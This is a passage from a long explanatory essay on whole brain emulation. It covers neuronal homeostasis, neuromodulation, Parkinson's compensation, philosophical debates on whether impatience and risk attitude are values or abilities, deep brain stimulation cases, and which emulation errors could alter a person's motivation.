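A second spike requires enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the cell after the first spike. A neuron therefore fires only once if either conductance is low. On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L shape along the two axes, and their average falls in the empty space inside the L. Only 28% of new neurons with conductances drawn from around the average fired a single spike.

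Averaging worked for the neurons that fired two or more spikes, but researchers have to measure several properties in the same cell to know when it is safe. An emulation that took its receptor numbers from one group of donors and its transporter numbers from another could contain a combination that no donor had.

### How a neuron corrects itself

A human neuron can live for decades, but its ion channels last only hours to weeks. It must keep replacing them in workable numbers, and homeostatic regulation is the process that does this. Most models describe it as a loop:

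1. When the neuron fires, calcium enters the cell.
2. The cell averages its calcium level over time and compares the average with a target.
3. If calcium is too low, the cell makes more channels. If calcium is too high, it makes fewer.
4. The new channels change the firing, which changes the calcium level, and the loop repeats.

For a single conductance g, with target T, a simple version of the rule is

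g ← g + k(T − calcium)g

Suppose k is 0.02, the target is 10 and the calcium level always equals g. If damage lowers g from 10 to 7, ten updates raise it to 9.5. The neuron needs only the target to do this, not a record of its original channels.

However, a single target can be met by the wrong activity, because steady firing and two kinds of bursting can all produce the same average calcium. Alonso, Rue and Marder (2023), in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage*, therefore used a model with three sensors that follow calcium at different speeds. When the slow-wave sensor reads too low, for example, the cell adds calcium channels and removes potassium channels.

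Even three sensors did not always keep the neuron bursting. In one simulation of the original model, the neuron reached the right bursting pattern within five minutes, but its channels kept changing. By 50 minutes, some conductances had grown by seven orders of magnitude and the neuron was firing steadily, although its sensor readings were almost at their targets. Alonso and colleagues added a limit on growth and a gate that turns regulation off once all three sensors reach their targets. With these changes, about 98% of 180 simulated neurons settled into bursting.

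Real cells may not rely on calcium alone. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* proposes, based on work in flies, that losing a particular channel can itself trigger compensation, regardless of the cell's activity.

### Where neuromodulators come in

Neuromodulators change the same ion channels that homeostasis regulates. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024) studied the resulting variation in channels in models of a crab neuron and a dopamine neuron. Model neurons with the same firing pattern differed mainly in how many channels they had overall and in the ratios between channel types.

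The overall number can hide a difference in how a neuron responds. In a simplified neuron at rest, the voltage is

V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + … + I)/(g₁ + g₂ + …)

where each g is a conductance, each E is the voltage that its channels pull towards, and I is the input current. With no input, doubling every g leaves V unchanged. With input, the same current moves V only half as far. In the simulations, too, multiplying all the conductances by 2 or 10 preserved the neuron's own firing but made it respond less to input. A dopamine neuron with too many channels of every kind could therefore have a normal background rate and still produce weak bursts when a reward arrived.

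In *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, Fyon and Drion (2026) took 200 model neurons that all fired steadily and switched them to bursting with a neuromodulator that changed two types of channel. Bursting let in more calcium, so homeostasis began to remove channels in the proportions that suited steady firing. Many neurons then burst irregularly or stopped bursting, although their calcium had returned to its target.

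When the neuromodulator's effect instead depended on the cell's activity, it kept correcting the two channels faster than homeostasis could disturb them, and the neurons continued bursting at the target calcium level. Experiments show that neuromodulation depends on activity, but the model's controller is an abstraction and doesn't represent a known molecular pathway. An emulation that treats dopamine as a fixed change to certain channels might work at first but fail once homeostasis responds.

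Neuromodulators can also make individuals more alike. Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022), in *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, isolated the same neuron in different crabs and measured how it responded to injected current. The responses varied less between animals after a high dose of a neuropeptide (a small protein that acts as a neuromodulator), seemingly in part because the peptide pushed all the neurons towards a similar maximum firing rate. Adding a second peptide made no further difference.

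In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024) cut the nerve that supplies the pyloric circuit with neuromodulators, then applied up to three peptides to the whole circuit. Combining peptides did reduce the differences between crabs at a total concentration of 30 nanomolar, but not at 1 or 1,000 nanomolar. So a wrong neuromodulator level could both shift a circuit's average behaviour and expose differences between individuals that the right level had hidden.

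Serotonin and dopamine affect synchrony differently in the crab's heart ganglion, where five large motor neurons fire almost in unison despite having different channels. In *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions*, Lane, Kick and colleagues (2018) measured how well one neuron's voltage predicted another's (R²). Serotonin lowered this from 0.97 to 0.89, and it had only partly recovered after half an hour. Dopamine left it unchanged, apparently because it strengthened the electrical connections between the neurons. When both were applied together, dopamine prevented the loss of synchrony.

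### Alike at rest, different under stress

Heat reveals hidden differences especially well, because it affects every protein in the circuit at once. Marder describes experiments in which the pyloric rhythm of virtually every crab sped up but kept its pattern as the temperature rose from 7°C to 23°C. At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down differently in each animal.

An animal's past also affected how well its circuit tolerated heat. Circuits from crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had stopped working by 31°C, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a strong rhythm. At the laboratory's usual 11°C, all the circuits looked normal.

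In *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026) simulated how a neuron could keep such a trace of its past. They exposed 20 model neurons three times to a high concentration of potassium, which at first stopped nearly all of them from bursting. In 19 of the 20, bursting returned faster during the second and third exposures. The number of channels had changed during the first exposure and then stayed close to its new value. Between exposures, faster changes in the voltages at which channels open maintained normal bursting, so a recording made under normal conditions would not have shown the change in channel number.

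An emulation that matches ordinary behaviour may therefore still have the wrong parameters. Its responses to disturbances are more informative. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) took 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that fired in alternation, and raised or lowered the conductance of each type of channel in turn. Certain combinations of conductances predicted whether a circuit would withstand a given change, even when the other conductances were unknown. A circuit's responses could therefore reveal something about its hidden parameters, at least in this family of circuits.

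Similar tests could compare the choices of a person and their emulation when short of sleep, under stress or on a dopamine drug. If scanning destroys the brain, researchers would have to record the person's responses beforehand. They would also need to repeat some of the tests, since the first exposure can change the response to the next. Passing would narrow down the possible parameters but wouldn't prove that the emulation's parameters were right, because two circuits that respond alike to one drug can respond differently to another.

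### Parkinson's disease before the symptoms

Parkinson's disease shows how much damage the human dopamine system can sustain before movement is noticeably impaired. Estimates vary, but when problems with movement first appear, patients have typically lost about half of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra and 70% to 80% of the dopamine in the worst-affected part of the striatum. Researchers disagree about how patients can move more or less normally until then.

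One proposal is that the surviving neurons make and release more dopamine. If each could triple its release, the total would stay normal until two thirds of the neurons had died. It would then fall to 75% of normal when three quarters had died and to 30% when nine tenths had, so steady damage would produce symptoms that seemed to begin suddenly.

Another proposal is that background dopamine can stay the same without any active response, because each neuron's death removes both its release (S) and its transporters (Vmax). If both halve, the halves cancel in the earlier equation for background dopamine, S × Km/(Vmax − S). But a burst, averaged over the tissue, would add half as much dopamine, and the remaining transporters would take about twice as long to clear it. The dopamine balance (D) could then be normal while the signal for prediction errors (δ) was weaker and slower. The cancellation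 fails when the surviving terminals are too far apart for dopamine to spread between them.

The striatum might also become more sensitive to dopamine, or other parts of the basal ganglia and the cortex might make up for the loss. In monkeys given a toxin that gradually kills dopamine neurons, some signs of increased dopamine turnover and receptor sensitivity appeared only after symptoms had started. Such late changes can't explain the silent period, so this evidence favours the passive account or compensation outside the dopamine system. The mechanisms could also work together, or matter at different stages.

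Increased sensitivity is an example of an error that only a challenge would reveal. Suppose that an emulation has 5 nanomolar (nM) of dopamine where the original had 10, but 41% more D2 receptors. With K = 7 nM, dopamine occupies 59% of the receptors in the original and 42% in the emulation, so the number of occupied receptors is the same. If a drug then adds 100 nM of dopamine to both for long enough to reach equilibrium, the number of occupied receptors rises by 60% in the original and by 125% in the emulation.

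The usual estimates of how much loss the brain can compensate for are based on movement, so they don't establish that motivation stays normal for as long. Someone who walks normally may already learn from rewards or weigh effort differently.

### Errors that compensation absorbs, delays or causes

Whether an error in an emulation lasts depends on whether the emulation includes homeostatic regulation and copies it correctly. Under the update rule described earlier, a wrong number of channels and a wrong target lead to very different results.

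| Error | g at the start | After 10 updates | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels 30% too low, target correct | 7 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Channels correct, target 30% too low | 10 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

Regulation corrects the first error, so an emulation with this fault would fail an early test and then improve. The second emulation would pass the early test and then get worse, because its faulty regulation rule would keep removing channels that were correct at the start. A better scan of the channels would not fix the rule. Real channel regulation can take days, so builders would have to repeat their tests long after starting the emulation.

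Regulation can also delay the effects of an error by using up the cell's reserves. If surviving dopamine neurons do raise their output in early Parkinson's disease, they have less room to respond to further loss. *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary, 2020) describes a related weakness in model neurons, where calcium feedback can keep a neuron working as it grows several times larger but can fail if the neuron loses particular ion channels.

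How much regulation can absorb depends on whether other parts can do the same job. Fyon and Drion blocked one type of channel at a time in 200 bursting neurons that had both homeostasis and activity-dependent neuromodulation:

- Blocking H-type channels, which open when the cell's voltage is very low, stopped none of the neurons from bursting.
- Blocking T-type calcium channels stopped half of them, and all of those recovered.
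- Blocking calcium-activated potassium channels stopped more than half. Nearly all recovered, but only after the researchers changed the neuromodulator's target, and their bursts remained abnormal.
- Blocking sodium channels stopped every neuron for good, because no other channel can start a spike.

Without homeostatic regulation, an emulation's errors would stay as they were, so early tests would be a better guide to its later behaviour. But the emulation could not recover from errors that a living brain would correct, or adapt to new conditions as the original brain would have.

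### From crabs to people

The crab experiments show that different circuits can produce similar behaviour and that challenging the circuits can reveal their differences. There is no obvious reason why this would not also hold in larger brains, and neurons in mammals also regulate their own activity. Marder speculates that people with epilepsy or post-traumatic stress disorder may be closer to a circuit "crash" that appears only under stress, but offers this as an analogy.

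The 2.2% of model circuits that passed a strict test cannot be used to estimate how many sets of dopamine parameters would preserve a person's patience. Adaptation also differs between cell types. *Excitatory and inhibitory hippocampal neurons differ in their homeostatic adaptation* shows this in rodent neurons given the same long-term treatment.

Regulation may also be weaker in neurons that store memories. In *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells*, researchers added a bacterial sodium channel to the neurons that store fruit flies' memories of smells. The cells fired less, and the flies could no longer learn to avoid a smell. When the channel was present only in adulthood, calcium signals in parts of the cells were normal again after four days, which suggests that regulation occurred but was limited.

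Because the human brain has so many neurons, some errors would mostly average out. If 10,000 neurons each had an independent error of 30%, the error in their average activity would be only about 0.3%. But an error in dopamine or serotonin would affect huge numbers of neurons in the same direction, so averaging would not reduce it.

Crab circuits and human motivation differ most in what counts as working properly. A crab needs a regular rhythm, and its neurons can hold their activity near levels that usually produce one. Even there, according to *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), regulation within each cell restores the circuit only if the whole circuit reliably performs well when its cells meet their targets. No one has found a cellular target that corresponds to a person's usual willingness to wait, make an effort or take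 a risk. Homeostasis might therefore return every neuron in an emulation to its normal firing rate and still leave the emulated person wanting different things from the original.

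## Are discount rates, risk attitudes and learning rates values or abilities?

Suppose Anna and Ben each win a choice between a weekend by the sea now and a ten-day holiday next year. Both would choose the ten days if the trips were on the same date, but Anna takes the weekend and Ben waits. In the models, Anna has a lower discount factor (γ), but that doesn't tell us whether she values something different from Ben or is worse at getting what they both value.

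A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake, and an ability is anything that helps them get what they value, such as a good memory or accurate predictions. A drug that makes Anna more patient helps her get what she already wants if patience is an ability, but changes what she wants if patience is a value. Fitting the models more precisely can't show which description is right, because both fit the same choices.

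### Is impatience a taste or a mistake?

Economists have traditionally treated impatience as a taste. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) describes the traditional view that one can criticise people for satisfying their desires inefficiently but not for having those desires. Stigler and Becker prefer to assume that tastes barely differ between people or change over time, so that differences in behaviour come from prices, incomes and skills. They note that this assumption, applied consistently, rules out time preference. Anna would then have to differ from Ben in her circumstances, perhaps because she is less likely to be free next year.

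Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blames it on a weak imagination. Without discounting, people should save far more than they do. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300.

But Ramsey was asking how much a nation should save, and many of the later enjoyments would belong to other people. In a private talk three years earlier, he had said that the far future, discounted at compound interest, was worth almost nothing to him. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, is convinced by the explanation that Ramsey used his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate he thought right for society in the paper. If so, his verdict on nations doesn't show that Anna is making a mistake.

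Ramsey also considered a nation that does discount the future. If its people discount the next fifty years steeply and later years gently, they will compare 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate while both are far off, but the people alive in 2000 will compare them at the steep rate. Only a constant rate avoids this conflict. A hyperbolic discounter, who plans to wait and then doesn't, has the same conflict with their later self. That inconsistency looks more like a failing than Anna's impatience does, if her discount rate is constant.

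The philosopher Parfit (1984) calls caring more about the near future the "bias towards the near", and compares it with preferring pain to be in the past, which few people regard as a mistake. In one of his examples, a patient wakes up in hospital not knowing whether he had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour painful operation later today. Most people in his place would hope for the first, although it involves more pain, because it would be over. If timing alone can never matter, this hope is irrational too. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, agrees that common sense accepts some time biases and rejects others, and that the difference is surprisingly hard to justify.

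One attempt to justify it appeals to compensation. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* quotes the philosopher David Brink, who argues that sacrificing now for a larger benefit later is rational because the same person gets the benefit. The natural reply is that Anna's distant future self may share few of her memories, aims and traits, so the compensation goes to someone who is only partly Anna.

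Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best defence of discounting, but argues that the standard version leads to preferences that others can exploit. The defence also fits poorly with the impatience that experiments measure, because volunteers remain much the same people during the few seconds they wait for a soft drink.

### Risk attitude as a third ingredient

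In standard decision theory, a cautious person differs from a bold one in how much they value the outcomes. The earlier example of a subjective value that levels off as rewards grow worked in this way. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* that this leaves something out. In her theory, a gamble with a chance p of the better of two outcomes is worth

u(worse) + φ(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

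where u is how much the person values an outcome and φ is how much weight they give to a chance of doing better. Buchak writes this function as r. If φ(p) = p, the rule is the standard one, and an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 5. If φ(p) = p², the same gamble is worth only 2.5. Two people can therefore agree on the value of every outcome and on every probability, and yet one takes a certain 4 while the other gambles.

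φ can explain a pair of choices, made famous by the economist Maurice Allais, that u cannot. Suppose a small prize is worth 1 and a large one 2. A person first chooses between the small prize for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the large prize, an 89% chance of the small one and a 1% chance of nothing. With φ(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.99² for the chance of winning at least the small prize, plus 0.10² for the chance of the extra unit, or about 0.99 in total. The certain prize is worth 1, so the person takes it.

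The second choice is between an 11% chance of the small prize, worth 0.012, and a 10% chance of the large one, worth 0.02. Now the person prefers the chance at the large prize. Many people have both preferences, but no values for the prizes can explain them together in the standard theory, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the same 89% chance of the small prize removed from each.

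Buchak treats a person's attitude to risk as a third component of rational preference, alongside what they want and what they believe. In her theory it isn't an ability, because no one risk function φ counts as more skilled than the others.

That is plausible for a single large decision, but less so for many small ones. Suppose someone faces 100 separate choices between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. Taking the 4 every time yields 400, while gambling every time yields 500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of yielding under 400. Refusing every gamble may reflect an unusual taste for certainty if the person understands this, but it is probably just bad planning if they have never considered the gambles together.

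### Preferences about preferences

We could also ask Anna whether she wants to be so impatient. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to determine what they do. In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a single preference ranking isn't enough to describe a person, and suggested that people also rank whole sets of preferences. Someone could rank a saver's preferences above their own and still spend everything they earn.

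People can act on these higher preferences. *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) models a consumer who makes an effort to discount future pleasures less, and examines how wealth, mortality and uncertainty affect how patient the consumer becomes. In this model, people can improve their patience to some extent, much as they can improve an ability. Anna's impatience gets in her way if she wishes she could wait, but if she has no such wish, Ben has no obvious reason to call it a defect.

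Impatience can be unwise even in someone who wants to be impatient. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) describes Proximus, a character Parfit invented, who wholeheartedly prefers intense pain later to mild pain now. Because Proximus endorses this preference, it is part of what he values, but Ramsey could still say that he has failed to imagine the later pain.

Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope raise another objection, that endorsement gives little help to people who are unsure which of their desires are really their own, because they may doubt their endorsements too. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) reply in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* that an endorsed desire belongs to a person's true self if it fits their other lasting values and beliefs. Those values can change, but only in ways that make sense given something the person already cared about.

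Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to be generous by showing him that he will die alone and despised, a fate he already dreaded. A drug that made him generous overnight might produce the same behaviour without giving him any reason for it.

### Sorting the parameters

Reward sensitivity (σ) to a particular good looks most like a value. If music comes to mean less to someone than chess, their priorities have changed. Temporary changes are different. Hunger, for example, makes food more attractive without changing what a person values in life.

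A general fall in reward sensitivity (σ) is harder to classify. Halving σ for every reward leaves the rewards in the same order but makes fewer of them worth any effort. Researchers often can't separate σ from the inverse temperature (β) using people's choices, so they may not know whether someone cares less about rewards, which would be a change in values, or chooses less consistently, which would probably be a loss of ability.

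The learning rate (α) looks most like an ability, because the best setting depends on the environment and a bad setting leads to poor predictions. But it can also shape what people come to value. Suppose two children expect violin lessons to be mildly enjoyable, with a stored value of 0.5. The first three lessons are worth −1 to each child, and all later ones would be worth 2. Each child gives up if the stored value falls below zero.

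| Learning rate | After one lesson | After three lessons | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | The child continues and comes to love playing |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | – | The child gives up after one lesson |

The children started with the same reward sensitivity and expectations, but twenty years later one may be a violinist who would give up a good salary to play, and the other may be indifferent to music. Unequal learning from wins and losses could similarly give someone a lasting attraction to gambling.

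Stigler and Becker would still say that the two adults have the same tastes. They discuss the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. In their model, listening builds a skill that makes each hour of music more rewarding, while the underlying taste stays fixed.

The learning rate seems better described as an ability that helps to form values. Changing it in childhood could then produce an adult who wants different things, while changing it later would mainly affect how well the person adapts. Counting only the fixed tastes beneath learning as values would also keep values distinct from abilities, but it would turn most of what people call their values into skills, because people learn to care about their work, their friends and their religion too.

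The discount factor is hard to classify as a value or an ability, partly because the same fitted number can have several causes. Each person in the next table behaves as if γ were about 0.90.

| Why the person seems impatient | Is this a value? | What would make the person more patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Cares 10% less about a reward for each step of delay | Yes, if pure time preference is ever a value | A change in the preference itself |
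| Correctly believes there is a 10% chance of dying at each step | No | A longer life expectancy |
| Believes the chance of dying is 10% when it is really 2% | No | Learning the true risk |
| Has a γ of 0.95 but feels every delay as twice its real length | Only in part | A more accurate sense of time |

Information alone can help the third person. This person at first takes the single unit in the earlier choice between one unit now and two after ten steps. After learning that the true risk is 2%, the person values the later reward at 1.63 units and waits. The first person already knows all the facts, so information would change nothing. An emulated person who expected to live longer than the original might also become more patient, even if the emulation had no errors.

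The dopamine balance (D) is also a mix of the two. It is partly an ability because, in OpAL*, an agent learns better when its D matches its surroundings. But raising D also makes an agent accept gambles whose odds it already knows, where there is nothing left to learn. In those choices, D works much more like one of Buchak's risk attitudes.

### A patient who chose mania

Whether these parameters are values or abilities matters in practice, because some patients with brain implants can switch between two sets of preferences. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation let him move, but it had also made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did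 not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but he became bedridden, and no setting in between worked.

The doctors considered him competent to decide only while the stimulation was off. In that state he chose to resume it, knowing it would make him manic again, and he entered a chronic psychiatric ward under a legal commitment.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon interprets this as a choice of the lesser evil, in which the patient accepted mania as a side effect because he wanted to move. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer for years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until near the end because he wanted to think clearly. The two men apparently valued clear thinking differently, and neither choice shows a lack of ability.

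Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may instead have felt more like himself when stimulated. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation without the patient's own account. The objection is fair, and Glannon's reading also goes beyond what the case report says about the man's reasons. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, retell the case and argue that the important question is whether patients experience such changes as disruptive or liberating. In interviews described in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, some people with OCD felt that stimulation had made them more themselves, while others reported changes in their behaviour that felt alien.

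Whatever his reasons for choosing stimulation, the Dutch patient was not endorsing everything he would want while manic. He could have valued walking enough to accept the mania and still regarded his spending sprees as a disaster.

Pugh and colleagues draw a related distinction between traits and values. They describe a 70-year-old man whose stimulation gave him strong sexual urges, which he disowned as soon as they had passed. Because his values were intact, he could still judge whether the treatment was worth it. They worry more about apathy, because a patient who no longer cares about anything may agree to continue the treatment out of indifference to what they have lost to it.

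Cases as extreme as the Dutch one are unusual, but milder changes may be common. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients rated themselves as less persistent after three months of stimulation, and their relatives said the patients thought ahead less. The patients had also reduced their dopamine medication, so stimulation may not be the only cause. By contrast, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation did not significantly alter patients' values, as judged by the activities they preferred. Both findings could be right, since someone can keep the same hobbies and friends while acting more impulsively.

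### Three ways to draw the line

These arguments suggest three criteria for deciding whether a changed parameter has changed a person's values:

- Ranked outcomes: would the person, knowing all the facts, put the possible outcomes in a different order?
- Reflective endorsement: does the person, on reflection, want to have the new preference?
- Stability: does the person keep the preference in different moods, on and off a drug, or with a device switched on and off?

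The table applies each criterion to five people and asks whether the feature described belongs to that person's values.

| Person | Ranked outcomes | Endorsement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped caring about music for good and doesn't mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has always learned slowly and wishes it were otherwise | No | No | Yes |
| Has always been impatient and regrets it | Only if the date is part of the outcome | No | Yes |
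| Has always been impatient and approves of it, like Proximus | Only if the date is part of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Gambles only on a dopamine drug, and approves of it only then | Only if the risk is part of the outcome | Yes on the drug, no off it | No |

The ranking criterion works well for reward sensitivity, but it cannot settle the contested cases. Anna and Ben agree about the value of "a ten-day holiday" but disagree about the value of "a ten-day holiday next year", so choosing which description to use already decides whether patience is a value.

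Endorsement is the only criterion that distinguishes the two impatient people. Its weakness is that whatever changes a preference may also change the person's opinion of it, as in apathy or a drug-induced enthusiasm for gambling.

Checking for stability can reveal that problem. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes asking patients with a brain stimulator about important treatments twice, once with the device on and once with it off. In its hypothetical case, a woman named Ruth has bowel cancer and is competent in both states. She refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life when the device is on and her mood is low, but feels able to face the risks when it is off.

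Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to handle such a conflict. Doctors could follow the preference from the patient's usual state, her latest preference or her earliest one. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider. Or they could redesign the treatment until she makes the same choice in both states. Meier and D'Sa do not choose among these options, because that would require a theory of the authentic self. The patient can't judge neutrally either, since the device is always either on or off when she decides.

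Stability is also both too strict and too lenient as a test of whether a trait is a value. Ordinary attitudes to risk may shift with circumstances, so demanding perfect stability would leave people with few values. In a field experiment, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, randomly changed people's opportunities and found that their risk preferences over time were consistent with preferences that depend on a person's situation. Yet lifelong slow learning would pass the test, even though the person doesn't value it.

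The most defensible approach is to correct any false beliefs and then check whether the person's endorsement of the preference is stable. Anna should first learn how likely she is to be free next year and how long a year will feel. If she still prefers the weekend, and is content with that preference on good days and bad ones, there is as much reason to call her impatience a value as there is to call Ben's patience one. If she regrets it whenever she reflects, it is closer to a lack of ability. If she approves of it in one state and regrets it in another, as Ruth might with her refusal, none of the three criteria can show which state reflects her values.

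## Which errors in a brain emulation would change what the person wants?

Suppose Ben waited for the ten-day holiday, but his emulation takes the weekend by the sea. The builders may have modelled his serotonin incorrectly, or the emulation may be reacting sensibly to life without a body. To tell which, the builders would need to know which errors are likely, how each would alter his choices, and how many choices they must observe to detect the change.

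### Proposed tests

Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations at two levels. Network tests would compare the emulation's firing rates, intervals between spikes and synchrony between neurons with recordings from real brains. Tests of the person would cover memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding. An emulation should match the original, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same standard, an emulation that made an impatient person patient would be wrong, even if the person welcomed the change. But none of the proposed tests is designed to measure how someone weighs a reward against effort, delay or risk.

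Existing benchmarks have the same gap. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, which gives a model ten seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. A dopamine level that drifted over several days would hardly affect the score. In a proposed "embodied Turing test", a virtual animal would have to behave like a real one in new surroundings. This test might detect a change in motivation, but it is still mostly a concept.

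Linssen and Koene also warn that low-fidelity emulations could predispose people to mental disorders, or create disorders that don't occur in nature. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that the human brain is prone to mental disorder, so an emulation that reproduced all its functions would be too. They add that anything people build has flaws, some of which might look like mental disorders.

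If the original person had a one in five chance of becoming depressed, a faithful emulation should have the same chance, so a risk inherited from the original isn't an error. Flaws introduced in building the emulation are more worrying, but Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention them only in passing and don't say which flaws would cause which disorders.

### What current emulations leave out

Some of the most complete brain models are of fruit flies. One by Shiu and colleagues (2024) has over 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, with a single adjustable number that scales the strength of every synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of its 164 experimental predictions were correct. But its neurons fire only when stimulated, so it has no background dopamine, and it treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as simply excitatory.

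Applying the same rule to the human striatum in OpAL shows why this matters. Dopamine would strengthen the "go" and "no-go" pathways equally, and the choice rule would become

Act = β(1 + D)(G − N)

The dopamine balance (D) would then act like the inverse temperature (β). In the earlier gambling example, raising D from 0 to 0.5 would increase the chance of a risky choice from 0.51 to 0.52 instead of 0.63. An emulation could therefore have perfect wiring and still respond wrongly to dopamine.

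In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the fly model to a virtual body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that simulated taste and dust activate sensory neurons, and a few of the brain's output neurons steer the body. The fly walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. But internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing", so going without food doesn't make the fly hungrier. After Eon's chief executive appeared to say the company had uploaded a fly, Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

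More demonstrations followed in September, when researchers released the map of the male fly's nervous system described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, and people connected it to video games and robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The model that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, barely uses what the fly would see and can play only the song it was trained on.

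An emulation can behave realistically even when its brain model is wrong. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through a trained artificial network. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs, because the training had made up for the wrong brain. A trained interface could also hide an error in an emulated person's motivation, so testers should finish adjusting the interface before the tests begin.

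Newer work compares a model's neural activity, as well as its movement, with that of living animals. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a virtual fly whose 96 leg muscles researchers each connected to the neurons that control them. When they prompted the fly to turn, some of its neurons showed activity similar to that of living flies. This is better evidence of an accurate emulation than a realistic walk, but it concerns movement, not motivation.

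Human-scale models are much less complete. Digital Twin Brain, a simulation of 86 billion neurons, has four types of receptor, all for the fast transmitters glutamate and GABA. It has no receptors for dopamine or serotonin.

### What a scan would miss

Better scans could supply some of the missing information. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail, can already show more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose training a program to convert such images into working parameters, with a range of uncertainty for each. To train it, researchers would have to record how tissue responds to drugs and stimulation, then image the same tissue. They don't yet have enough of this paired data.

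Even a perfect scan would be a snapshot. Kording and colleagues point out that it can't show the brain's neuromodulatory state at that moment. Markers for receptors, transporters and the enzymes that make neuromodulators would only narrow the possibilities. Builders would probably still have to estimate:

- the concentrations of dopamine and serotonin, and how fast the neurons that release them were firing
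- how quickly each transporter works
- how much a connection changes after a good or bad outcome
- the targets of homeostatic regulation

Some of these signals are hard to predict from wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in worms. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

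### Five plausible errors

The table combines these gaps with the evidence on motivation. An asterisk marks a claim inferred from a model or from separate findings that no experiment has tested directly.

| Error | Parameter affected | Predicted change | Strength of evidence | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine transporters too slow | Dopamine balance (D) rises*, learning rate (α) falls* | Accepts more effort and risk*, learns more slowly* | Good for the dopamine level, mixed for choices | Gambles with stated odds, with and without a drug that blocks transporters |
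| Too few D2 receptors | D falls* | Refuses hard work for large rewards*, less patient* | Fairly good in rats and monkeys, limited in people | Offers that vary reward, effort and delay separately |
| Too little serotonin | Discount factor (γ) or confidence in reward falls | Takes smaller, sooner rewards or gives up waiting | Modest for brief changes, very weak for lasting ones | Delayed rewards of different sizes and probabilities |
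| Connections change too much after each outcome | α rises* | Keeps old preferences, but abandons new activities sooner after a bad start* | Good that such changes support learning, weak for lasting tastes | New tasks in which the odds change |
| Homeostatic target too low in dopamine neurons | D and α fall gradually* | Normal at first, then increasingly apathetic* | Only model neurons and simple circuits | The same effort task repeated over weeks |

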